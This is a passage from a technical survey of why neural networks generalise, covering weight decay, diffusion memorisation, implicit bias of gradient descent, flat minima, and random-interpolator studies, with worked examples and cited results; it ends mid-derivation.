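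λ = 108·N^0.398·R^0.660/U^0.870

where N is the number of weights, R the number of passes and U the number of different tokens. Doubling the passes raises the best value by 58% and doubling the model raises it by 32%, while doubling the data lowers it by 45%. This is what one would expect if weight decay is preventing overfitting, since larger models and more repetition make overfitting easier and more data makes it harder.

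Ensembling, another old remedy, became useful again. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, so that their mistakes partly cancel. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, three models with 300 million weights each did better together than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. The best ensembles used members trained with less weight decay and more passes over the data, which would have overfitted more on their own.

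D'Angelo and colleagues write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but soften this to "seldom" in their conclusion. Given the work on repeated text, even "seldom" looks too strong. Still, these results don't make regularisation the main explanation of generalisation. The weakly regularised model had a loss of 3.88 on text it had never trained on, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among 48 tokens from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Strong weight decay improved on that considerably, but the model had most of its ability to predict new text without it.

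### When diffusion models start to memorise

The question of when to stop training is particularly clear for image generators. A diffusion model makes images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. If it minimised its training loss perfectly, it would only reproduce its training images, unless the number of those images grew exponentially with the number of pixels. In practice, diffusion models trained on enough images produce new ones.

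Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, traced this to the length of training. They trained networks with 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. The quality of the generated faces stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of photographs. Copying began after roughly 300 steps for each photograph in the training set, so it started later with larger sets. With 1,000 photographs, the model made good, new faces from about 100,000 to 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 it continued to do so until about 3 million.

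Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay before memorisation grew in proportion to the number of photographs even when they used every photograph at every step. In that setup, all the models had used each of their photographs equally often after a given number of steps, so repetition alone does not explain why models with fewer photographs memorise sooner. Larger networks learned faster but also memorised faster, so they need to be stopped earlier.

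The researchers attribute the delay to the spectral bias of networks. The function that would fit the training images exactly has a smooth part, which is close to the right answer for faces in general, and a sharply varying part that depends on the individual photographs. Training fits the smooth part first. In a simplified model that the researchers could solve, the time needed to learn each pattern is the inverse of an eigenvalue, just as with the tangent kernel. Early stopping thus works here by taking advantage of the order in which gradient descent learns.

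Where the order is different, early stopping can be a mistake. In the division experiment by Power and colleagues, the loss on new equations began to rise after about 100 steps and did not start falling again until about 100,000. Stopping when the loss first rose would have produced a network that could not yet divide.

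## Does gradient descent itself select solutions that generalise?

Even without added regularisers, gradient descent may favour some solutions that fit the training data over others. This preference is called implicit regularisation because it comes from the training algorithm rather than from a term added to the loss. For linear models, researchers can prove which of the many fitting solutions gradient descent selects. They know much less about deep networks. The best-known proposal is that training settles in flat minima, around which the loss rises slowly as the weights change.

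### The smallest weights that fit

Suppose that a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and that its only training example is x = (1, 2) with the answer y = 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit this example, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). With half the squared error as the loss, a step of gradient descent is

w ← w + η(5 − w·x)x

Every step therefore moves the weights along (1, 2). If they start at zero and η = 0.1, they go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and approach (1, 2). Every other fit equals (1, 2) plus some multiple s of (2, −1), which is perpendicular to x. By Pythagoras, its squared norm is 5 + 5s², so (1, 2) is the fit with the smallest norm.

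The same argument works for any number of examples. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of it to introduce harder cases. Each step adds a weighted sum of training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain such a sum. Any other weights that fit the data equal the final ones plus a vector perpendicular to every training input, so they have a larger norm. Stochastic gradient descent also moves only along training inputs, so its randomness doesn't change this result.

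Other choices do change the solution. Gradient descent starting from (2, −1) ends at (3, 1). An algorithm that always adjusts only the weight with the steepest slope goes from zero to (0, 2.5). The units of the inputs also matter. If we measure the first input in units a tenth as large, the example becomes (10, 2), and gradient descent from zero finds the function 4.81x₁ + 0.10x₂ in the original units, instead of x₁ + 2x₂.

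Choosing the solution with the smallest norm helps only if that solution suits the data. The model above is perfect if the right answer is always x₁ + 2x₂, but if the right answer is always 5x₁, the model predicts 0 instead of 10 for the new input (2, −1). The conditions for benign overfitting describe when smallest-norm solutions predict well despite noisy labels.

### The widest margin

Classifiers are usually trained with a different loss, such as the logistic loss. For an input x with label y = +1 or −1, this loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m = y(w·x) and w is the weight vector. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps growing them without converging. The predicted class depends only on the direction of w, however, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent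 on Separable Data* that this direction converges.

Their theorem applies whenever some linear classifier gets every training example right and the steps are small enough. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + a remainder

where ŵ is the smallest set of weights for which y(ŵ·x) is at least 1 on every example. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, so the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ. This direction gives the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example. Unlike the result for squared error, it doesn't depend on where the weights start. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the widest margin as the counterpart, for classification, of the smallest norm in regression.

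This happens because an example's influence on the gradient shrinks like e⁻ᵐ. If m is 10 for one example and 12 for another, the first has about 7 times as much influence. If the weights double, the values become 20 and 24, and the ratio rises to about 55. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect its direction.

Take the points (1, 0) and (2, 3) with label +1, and their mirror images (−1, 0) and (−2, −3) with label −1. When the weights start at zero, all four points have equal influence, and the first step goes along (1, 1). The resulting boundary classifies every point correctly but passes within 0.71 of the nearest ones. As the weights grow, the two outer points lose their influence, and the weights then grow only along (1, 0). The boundary slowly turns until it is a distance of 1 from the nearest points, the largest distance possible for a boundary through the origin.

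This turning is very slow. The training loss falls like 1/t, but the difference from the final direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why accuracy can keep improving when the training loss is already tiny. The loss on new data can also rise while accuracy improves, because growing weights make the remaining wrong predictions more confident.

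They saw both effects in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, its loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error on those images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. But the held-out error was already 9.1% after 400 passes, when the network still misclassified 0.07% of its training images. The next 3,600 passes reduced it by only 0.2 points, so the slow widening of the margin after the network has fitted its training data contributes little here.

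For deep networks the theory is weaker. According to *Position* (2026), Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a power of that number. ReLU networks without the constants b have this property. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, kept growing after the networks fitted the data. However, it is hard to work out what a wide margin in terms of a deep network's weights implies about the function the network computes, and Soudry and colleagues note that many different solutions can share the same widest margin.

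The result also depends on the algorithm. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, had not reached the widest margin on one simple dataset after two million passes. Gradient descent also finds the widest margin for randomly labelled examples if a classifier can separate them, but that margin can't help predict the labels of new examples.

### From small norms to low rank

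Gradient descent has a different bias when the model multiplies weights together, as every network with more than one layer does. The simplest case is filling in the gaps in a table, such as the ratings that viewers would give to films they have not seen. A table has rank 1 if each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. A table of rank r is a sum of r such tables, and can't be made from fewer. In the table

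| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Viewer 2 | 2 | ? |

the missing rating must be 1 if the table has rank 1, because viewer 2 then gives every film half of viewer 1's rating.

If gradient descent adjusts the entries directly, starting from zero, the missing entry stays at zero because it never affects the training loss. Suppose instead that the table is a product of two tables, W = W₂W₁, and gradient descent adjusts the numbers in both. This is a two-layer network without ReLUs. Each weight now affects several entries, and if the weights start close enough to zero, the missing entry approaches 1. The two factors could represent any table, so the low rank comes from training.

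Gunasekar and colleagues found the same with larger tables. Gradient descent on the factors accurately recovered a 50-by-50 table of rank 2 from 300 measurements if it started near zero and took small steps. They conjectured that it always finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. These values are the sizes of the perpendicular rank-1 parts that make up the table. They proved the conjecture for a special class of measurements.

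Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how quickly each singular value σ grows when the table is a product of N factors:

rate of change of σ = N·σ^(2 − 2/N)·p

where p measures how strongly the training loss favours that rank-1 part. With N = 1, the rate doesn't depend on σ. With N = 2 it is proportional to σ, so parts that are already large grow faster, and more factors strengthen this effect.

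Suppose two parts start at 0.001, and p stays at 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. When the first part reaches 1, the second has reached about 0.5 with one factor, 0.03 with two and 0.006 with three. If the first part is enough to fit the observed entries, training stops before the second becomes significant. In real training p changes as the fit improves, but experiments on tables of rank 5 and 10 showed the same pattern. When few entries were available, three or four factors filled in the rest much more accurately than two.

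These experiments also cast doubt on the conjecture about the nuclear norm. With few observed entries, gradient descent found solutions with a lower effective rank, a measure of how many singular values matter, but a larger nuclear norm than necessary. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) then gave a counterexample, a 4-by-4 matrix with six known entries. One fit has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400, but gradient descent with a tiny initialisation and tiny steps finds a fit with rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002.

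### A preference that no norm describes

Perhaps some other norm would work. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled this out with a table of only four entries:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a (unknown) | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The usual norms are smallest when a = 0, and every norm grows without limit as a does. The table never has rank 1 exactly, since that would require a × 0 = 1 × 1, but it gets closer to rank 1 as a grows. A bias towards small norms would therefore keep a small, while a bias towards low rank would make it grow without limit.

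The outcome depends on the sign of the determinant, which is the product of a and the bottom-right entry minus the product of the other two. Razin and Cohen prove that if the matrix is a product of two or more factors, suitably balanced at the start, and the training steps are infinitely small, the determinant never changes sign. With random starting weights, it is positive half the time. Let c be the current bottom-right entry. When the two entries that should be 1 are nearly right, a positive determinant means that a·c is greater than about 1. Training has to reduce c to zero, so a must grow without limit. By the time the training loss reaches 0.00005, c is at most 0.01 and a is at least 98 in absolute value.

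Every norm therefore goes to infinity while the table approaches rank 1. In experiments with ordinary small steps, a grew as the loss fell, most clearly with three or more factors. If the bottom-right entry is slightly different from zero, a stays finite, but it can still be far larger than in the fit with the smallest norm. Razin and Cohen also found a tendency towards low rank in a type of nonlinear network, and think a suitable notion of rank may be the key to generalisation in deep learning.

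This is a strong argument against using a single norm to describe what gradient descent favours, but it doesn't show that low rank leads to good predictions. If the true value of a was 0, gradient descent's prediction is very wrong. The bias towards low rank helps with film ratings because a few tastes explain many of the ratings. Gradient descent seems responsible for the bias in at least some cases. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in very wide factorisations of certain kinds, picking weights at random until they fit the data does no better than chance.

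### Estimating the hidden penalty

For ordinary networks, implicit regularisation can be measured as an alternative to proof. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that if training ends where the training loss still has a slope, something must be balancing that slope. Suppose a model has one weight, its training loss is ½(w − 3)², and training ends at w = 2. The slope of the loss there is −1. A penalty of ½λw² has a slope of 2λ there, so λ = 0.5 balances it exactly. With many weights, the method finds the penalty strength that best cancels the whole gradient, and measures how much of the gradient remains.

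The method passed several tests where the answer was already known. In ReLU networks trained with explicit weight penalties, it recovered the penalty strengths accurately unless they were very weak or very strong. In a linear regression with 1,000 examples and ten inputs, it recovered the penalty theoretically equivalent to stopping gradient descent after 500 steps.

This approach was less successful with dropout. Rudoler and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with various dropout rates and looked for an equivalent penalty on the squared weight norm. The best penalty explained only a small part of the gradient, and networks retrained with it in place of dropout did not match the original networks' test performance. Dropout in a deep network therefore has an effect that ordinary weight decay does not reproduce.

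A variation of the method compares each training step with the path that infinitely small steps would follow. David Barrett and Benoit Dherin had calculated that ordinary steps of size η stay closer to the path for a modified loss,

L(w) + (η/4)·|∇L(w)|²

so larger steps should steer training away from steep regions. Rudoler and colleagues estimated the strength of this extra term from training steps and compared it with the formula. They also reproduced the earlier finding that stronger effects of this kind go with higher test accuracy.

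The method's main limitation is that someone must first guess the form of the penalty. It can also miss implicit regularisation entirely. In the example with x = (1, 2), gradient descent follows the gradient exactly and ends where the gradient is zero, so there is no imbalance to measure, even though training has selected one of infinitely many solutions.

### Flat minima

The extra term in Barrett and Dherin's formula is zero at every minimum, so it affects the path but doesn't rank the minima. The shape of the loss around each minimum might rank them. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber gave the classic argument for this in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* in the 1990s, with a longer version in 1997. Keeping the loss low requires more precise weights at a sharp minimum than at a flat one. If a weight between −1 and 1 has to be correct to within 0.001, there are about 1,000 values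 to choose from, which takes about ten bits. If it only has to be correct to within 0.25, two bits are enough. Describing 1,000 such weights therefore takes about 10,000 bits at the sharp minimum and 2,000 at the flat one. According to the minimum description length principle, the network with the shorter description should overfit less.

They built an algorithm that looks for flat minima by searching for the largest box in the space of weights within which the training error stays acceptable. In one test, networks learned to classify points from 200 noisy examples, and the lowest possible error was 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks had errors 1.1 to 1.4 points above that limit, while ten trained with the new algorithm were at most 0.25 points above it. But the algorithm also removed unnecessary neurons, which may account for some of the improvement. And because it looked for flat minima deliberately,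 the test does not show that ordinary training finds them.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, provided evidence that gradient descent sometimes selects solutions that generalise. They trained six networks in two ways, estimating each gradient from either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They measured sharpness as the largest increase in training loss they could find within a tiny box around the final weights, as a percentage of one plus the loss at those weights.

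| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
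| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case. Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima, while larger batches have too little noise to do this. Even the sharp minima were steep in only about 5% of directions.

Despite this correlation, large batches do not have to generalise worse. Changing the batch size also changes the number of updates in each pass through the training set, which is only ten when each batch holds a tenth of the data. Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, so they did not stop too early. Even so, *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributes the lower accuracy to too few updates and argues that an adjusted training schedule can remove the difference. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) also describes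 ImageNet training that used batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy, by starting with smaller steps and then raising the step size in proportion to the batch size.

### Changing the flatness without changing the function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a ReLU network, we can multiply one layer's weights by a positive number α and divide the next layer's by α without changing any output, but the loss around the new weights can have a very different shape.

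The network a·ReLU(wx) fits a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1, whenever a and w are positive and aw = 1. All such fits compute the same function. With half the squared error as the loss, the greatest curvature of the loss at such a fit is a² + w². This is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 10,000 when w = 100 and a = 0.01, so two networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness by a factor of 5,000.

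Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low. Dinh and colleagues show that this volume is infinite for nearly every minimum of such a network, so the definition makes them all equally flat and can't distinguish between them.

The objection rules out raw sharpness as an explanation of why a function generalises, because the same function can have almost any sharpness. Sharpness could still correlate usefully with generalisation among the networks that training produces, since gradient descent from an ordinary start rarely leads to such lopsided weights. One could also compare only the flattest version of each function. In the small example, that version has |a| = |w| and also the smallest weight norm, so flatness there adds nothing to a preference for small weights. Researchers have proposed measures that cancel out some kinds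 of rescaling, but *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling individual neurons can still change several of these measures, and describes the general problem as unsolved.

### Flatness and test error in larger comparisons

In 2020 Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained over 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied settings and used them to compare more than 40 proposed predictors of generalisation. Measures of sharpness were among the best, especially those based on changing each weight in proportion to its size. Many measures based on norms did poorly, and some correlated negatively with generalisation.

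In 2023, however, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness measures that do not change under rescaling did not correlate well with generalisation overall. They tested image networks trained from scratch and large pretrained models adapted to new tasks, including the language model BERT. Sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the step size, which can improve or worsen test accuracy depending on the task. In several cases, the sharper models did better on data from a different source. The earlier correlation may therefore reflect the settings that Jiang's group varied.

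Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For some combinations of architecture and data, they proved that flat solutions generalise. For others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and algorithms designed to find flat minima reach those solutions. In a third group, some of the flattest solutions also generalise badly, but the algorithms still reach ones that generalise well, so flatness alone can't explain their success.

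Extreme flatness can even stop a network from learning. In *Flatland* (2026), Leonardo Galli and colleagues designed methods that take nearly the largest steps that keep training stable. According to a summary by the Munich Center for Machine Learning, *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026), some runs reached the flattest regions very early and then got stuck, with accuracy close to random guessing. The gradients for their hidden layers had become too small for the network to learn useful features. Other runs stayed near the flattest regions without reaching them, and often achieved low training loss and high test accuracy. Limiting the largest steps could make failed runs succeed. The failed runs show that a network can be extremely flat because its weights have almost no useful effect. They are not counterexamples to the claim that flat minima generalise, because they had not learned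 their training data.

### When flatness implies smoothness

Large steps can favour flat minima even without noise. Near a minimum with curvature c, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc at each step. If c is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can therefore settle only where the curvature is at most 20.

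For a network with one input and one hidden layer, Dan Qiao and colleagues showed in 2024 that this limits how much the learned function can bend. If many training examples lie well beyond a neuron's kink, changing its weights alters the output at all of them, so a large change of slope at the kink makes the loss sharp. Apart from terms for noise and prediction error, the total bending is at most

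1/η − ½

where kinks in the middle of the data count fully and those near the edges count for little. Large steps therefore force the function to be fairly smooth in the middle of the data, and can prevent the network from fitting noisy labels exactly. Under mild conditions, its squared error there falls almost as n^(−4/5), so halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many examples. This rate is nearly the best possible for functions with limited total bending.

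The exception for the edges matters much more when the input has many dimensions. In one dimension, only 5% of an interval lies in the outermost 5% of its radius, but in 100 dimensions more than 99% of a ball does. A flat surface can then cut off a small region containing only one or two training points. A neuron that is active only in that region can have large weights and still leave the loss flat, because it affects so few examples.

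Tongtong Liang and colleagues proved in 2025 that this severely weakens the guarantee. Flat solutions still generalise given enough data, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables, a problem they call neural shattering. Solutions with small weights avoid this exponential growth. Weight decay favours such solutions, and it penalises a neuron's weights even if the neuron affects very few examples. For images, which have many input variables, flatness in this sense is therefore a much weaker restriction than a small weight norm. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer.

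### Training without random batches

Image networks can generalise well without the noise from small batches. In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 using exact gradients, computed from every training image at each step. With settings designed for small batches, this full-batch training did much worse than small-batch training. Training for longer and limiting unusually large gradients closed most of the gap, and adding an explicit penalty on gradient size closed the rest. An 18-layer network then reached more than 95% accuracy on new images, about as high as with small batches.

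Good generalisation on this dataset therefore does not require the randomness of small batches. That randomness may still help, because Geiping's group partly replaced its effects with a penalty similar to the one Barrett and Dherin derived for large steps. The result is consistent with the theory for simpler models, where gradient descent finds solutions with small norms, wide margins and low rank without any noise. The experiment does not establish whether a network needs gradient descent, since full-batch training still starts from small random weights and follows the gradient.

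## Would networks generalise without gradient descent?

Researchers can test this by replacing gradient descent with random guessing. They set all the weights at random, check whether the network labels every training example correctly, and repeat until a network passes. That network is a random interpolator, a random choice from all the weight settings that fit the training data. The data only determine which guesses pass, so any high accuracy on new examples must come from the architecture together with the distribution of the random weights, not from the optimiser.

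This procedure, known as guess and check, is far too slow for ordinary tasks. If each guess assigned examples to two classes by coin flip, fitting 16 examples would take about 65,000 attempts, and fitting 32 would take about 4 billion. With ten classes, fitting even 16 examples would take about 10¹⁶ attempts.

### Guessing the weights of small image networks

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, reported that guess and check reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. They explain this with the volume hypothesis, which is that among all weights that fit the training data, those that predict well fill a much larger volume than those that predict badly. If so, almost any method that finds weights that fit the training data will find ones that predict well.

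In their talk *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues describe training sets of only 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. This network can fit all its training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong, so fitting the training set did not guarantee good test accuracy.

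The match with gradient descent depended on how they compared the networks. They rescaled each layer to a standard size, because larger weights can lower the loss without changing any prediction, and then compared only networks with similar losses. They acknowledge that gradient descent would have done much better without this grouping, because most random interpolators had higher losses. For larger training sets, they used other gradient-free searches, such as adjusting one weight at a time, and again found similar accuracy. But such a search is itself an optimiser, and they say these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

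Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNets that told handwritten zeros from sevens, with 16 training images. With starting weights between −1 and 1, gradient descent averaged 83.6% on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. Weights this large produce large outputs, so once every training label is right, the loss and its gradients are tiny and training practically stops. With standard, smaller starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. Smaller weights didn't help guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change the network's answers, and it made more than four times as many errors as gradient descent.

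Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from random interpolators, which already fitted the data, and it improved almost all of them. Networks as good as those that gradient descent finds must therefore fill only a small part of the fitting volume, at least with so few examples. Still, the 82.8% accuracy achieved without gradient descent is far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Larger training sets

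Sixteen images may be too few to rule out most bad networks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) tested this with up to 600 images from ten classes, using networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Guess and check would take too long with this many images, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy.

Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, comes from statistical physics. It wanders through the weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. If g is the current estimate of the number of settings with a given pair of accuracies, it accepts a move with probability

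min(1, g(old pair)/g(new pair))

and then raises the estimate for the pair where it ends up. This steers it away from common pairs and towards rare ones. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are accurate up to a common factor. Among settings with perfect training accuracy, the most common test accuracy is the one that a random interpolator would almost certainly have. The longest run took 645 hours.

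These test accuracies are for the smallest of the three networks, which has about 76,000 weights. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. Gradient descent used the whole training set at each step.

| Training images | MNIST, random interpolator | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random interpolator | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
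| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the training set grows. They think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets. In many of Yang's models, typical networks with low training loss predicted about as well as, or better than, networks trained with carefully tuned gradient descent.

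The evidence for this trend is weaker than it looks, because the largest possible gap in percentage points shrinks as accuracy rises. With 30 images from MNIST, the random interpolators made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Pakman and colleagues also tested small-batch training, which gives twelve comparisons across the three networks and two datasets. In four of them, the gap grew between 300 and 600 images.

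### Why random weights favour simple functions

Pakman and colleagues argue that random weights tend to produce simple functions, and they regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this more basic tendency. They do so because the large volume of good weights does not explain why random interpolators beat chance. How well a function predicts depends on the correct answers for new inputs, which have no effect on the volume of weights that produce it.

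One measure of a function's simplicity is its description length, the number of bits needed to specify it in a fixed code. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) use an imaginary code to show how random settings can favour short descriptions. Suppose every description ends with a marker, and a computer ignores whatever follows it. We fill 1,000 bits by flipping coins, so every string is equally likely. A given function with a 10-bit description, marker included, appears whenever the first ten bits are right, whatever the other 990 are. This happens on average once in 1,024 attempts. A given function with a 30-bit description appears only about once in a billion attempts.

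The preference for short descriptions comes from the ignored bits. If we chose evenly among descriptions with nothing after the marker, a short one would be no more likely than a long one. Neural networks can also have weights that make no difference. If a neuron's output weight is zero, for example, its input weights can take any values. A function that needs only a few neurons leaves many weights free, so many combinations of weights produce it.

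Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this preference in a small network. It had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two layers of 40 ReLU neurons, and a yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. If random weights produced them all equally often, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions appeared again and again. The probabilities closely followed a curve in which the r-th most common function has probability

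1/(88.7·r)

so the most common one would appear in about 1% of draws. Extended to every function, the curve covers 39 orders of magnitude, although even ten billion draws can directly confirm only the top ten or so.

To measure simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns in a function's list of 128 outputs, much as file compression does. It is a stand-in for the length of the shortest program that produces the list, which no algorithm can compute in general. Every high-probability function had low complexity. This agrees with a general result about maps from random settings to outputs, which bounds the probability P of a function f:

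P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K is the approximate description length, and a and b do not depend on f. The bound implies that complicated functions are rare, but not that every simple function is common. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the network on more complicated target functions, its error on new inputs rose, and it failed to generalise when the target was random.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Chris Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption that stochastic gradient descent chooses almost evenly among the weights that fit the training data. They estimated how often training arrives at each function and how often a random interpolator computes it. The two probabilities correlated strongly, and the paper concludes that gradient descent is not the main source of inductive bias. Peleg and Hein object that the estimates for random interpolators rely on an approximation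 for infinitely wide networks. A strong correlation can also hide differences that matter in practice. When probabilities range over dozens of orders of magnitude, a tenfold discrepancy between the two barely affects the correlation, but a tenfold preference for functions with 4% error over those with 17% would greatly improve average accuracy.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the preference for simple functions by moving networks from an ordered regime to a chaotic one, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. According to Pakman and colleagues, this weakened the preference and made generalisation worse. In the ordered regime, the preference exactly offset the growing number of complicated functions. There are about 2ᵏ functions with a description length of k bits, so if each has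 a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, every level of complexity is about equally likely overall. Each simple function is then much more likely than each complicated one, but the network can still learn a complicated function if the data require it.

### A small network inside a large one

Buzaglo and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that a small network, the teacher, labels every possible example correctly, and that a larger network, the student, learns from n of those examples by guess and check. If a random student has probability p of computing exactly the teacher's function, guess and check will usually stop within a few times 1/p attempts, because the teacher's function always fits. In effect, it chooses from a list of about 1/p functions fixed before it sees any data.

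A function with a true risk above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any such function on the list fits is therefore at most about e^(−εn)/p, and this is small once n is well above log(1/p)/ε. More precisely, the true risk is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if n is larger than

[log(1/p) + 3·log(2/δ)]/ε

The remaining step is to show that p is not too small. Suppose that both networks have 100 inputs and one hidden layer, with 5 hidden neurons in the teacher and 1,000 in the student, and that every weight takes one of four values, including zero. The student computes the teacher's function if five of its neurons copy the teacher's 505 weights and the other 995 have output weights of zero. That fixes 1,500 weights and leaves 99,500 free, so p is at least 4⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. About 20,900 examples are then enough for the true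 risk to be below 10% with 95% probability. A bound that counted all 101,000 weights would require 1.4 million examples.

The guarantee applies to an overparametrised network, but not when the labels are random. The teacher's 505 weights hold only 1,010 bits, so no teacher of this size could fit 20,900 random labels except by an extraordinary coincidence. The result therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones, as a good explanation must, provided that a small teacher exists for the real ones. Nobody knows how small a teacher for photographs could be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that, for ResNet50 with two-bit weights, their bound would match the network's actual ImageNet error of about 25% if a teacher with about 159,000 weights existed, but they could not check whether one does.

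### Continuous weights and wrong labels

With continuous weights, a random weight has zero probability of being exactly zero, so exact copies of the teacher have no volume. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solves this problem by allowing approximate copies. The copied weights can vary within short intervals, and each surplus neuron has a constant b so negative that its ReLU outputs zero. Most of the weights leading out of the surplus neurons can then take any value in the permitted range.

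Madhow and Wang define the risk as the share of new inputs on which the network misses the right answer by more than the tolerance allowed in training. If a small ReLU network approximates the target to within half that tolerance, the risk of a random interpolator is, with high probability, at most about

wdWD/n

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. Here w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of training examples. The factor d arises because small errors in the copied weights can grow from layer to layer, and it can shrink if the small network is unusually stable.

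A large network with W = 1,000 and D = 10 has about nine million weights. If the small network has w = 10 and d = 3, the product wdWD is 300,000, so the bound becomes informative with far fewer examples than weights. But the product still grows with the large network's size, quadrupling when W and D both double. The theorem can explain why a large network need not overfit badly, but not why enlarging a network often improves its predictions.

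The result also extends to training sets in which someone has altered m of the labels. The proof adds narrow spikes to the small network, one for each wrong label, and then counts approximate copies of the combination. The bound becomes about

W(wD + m)d/n

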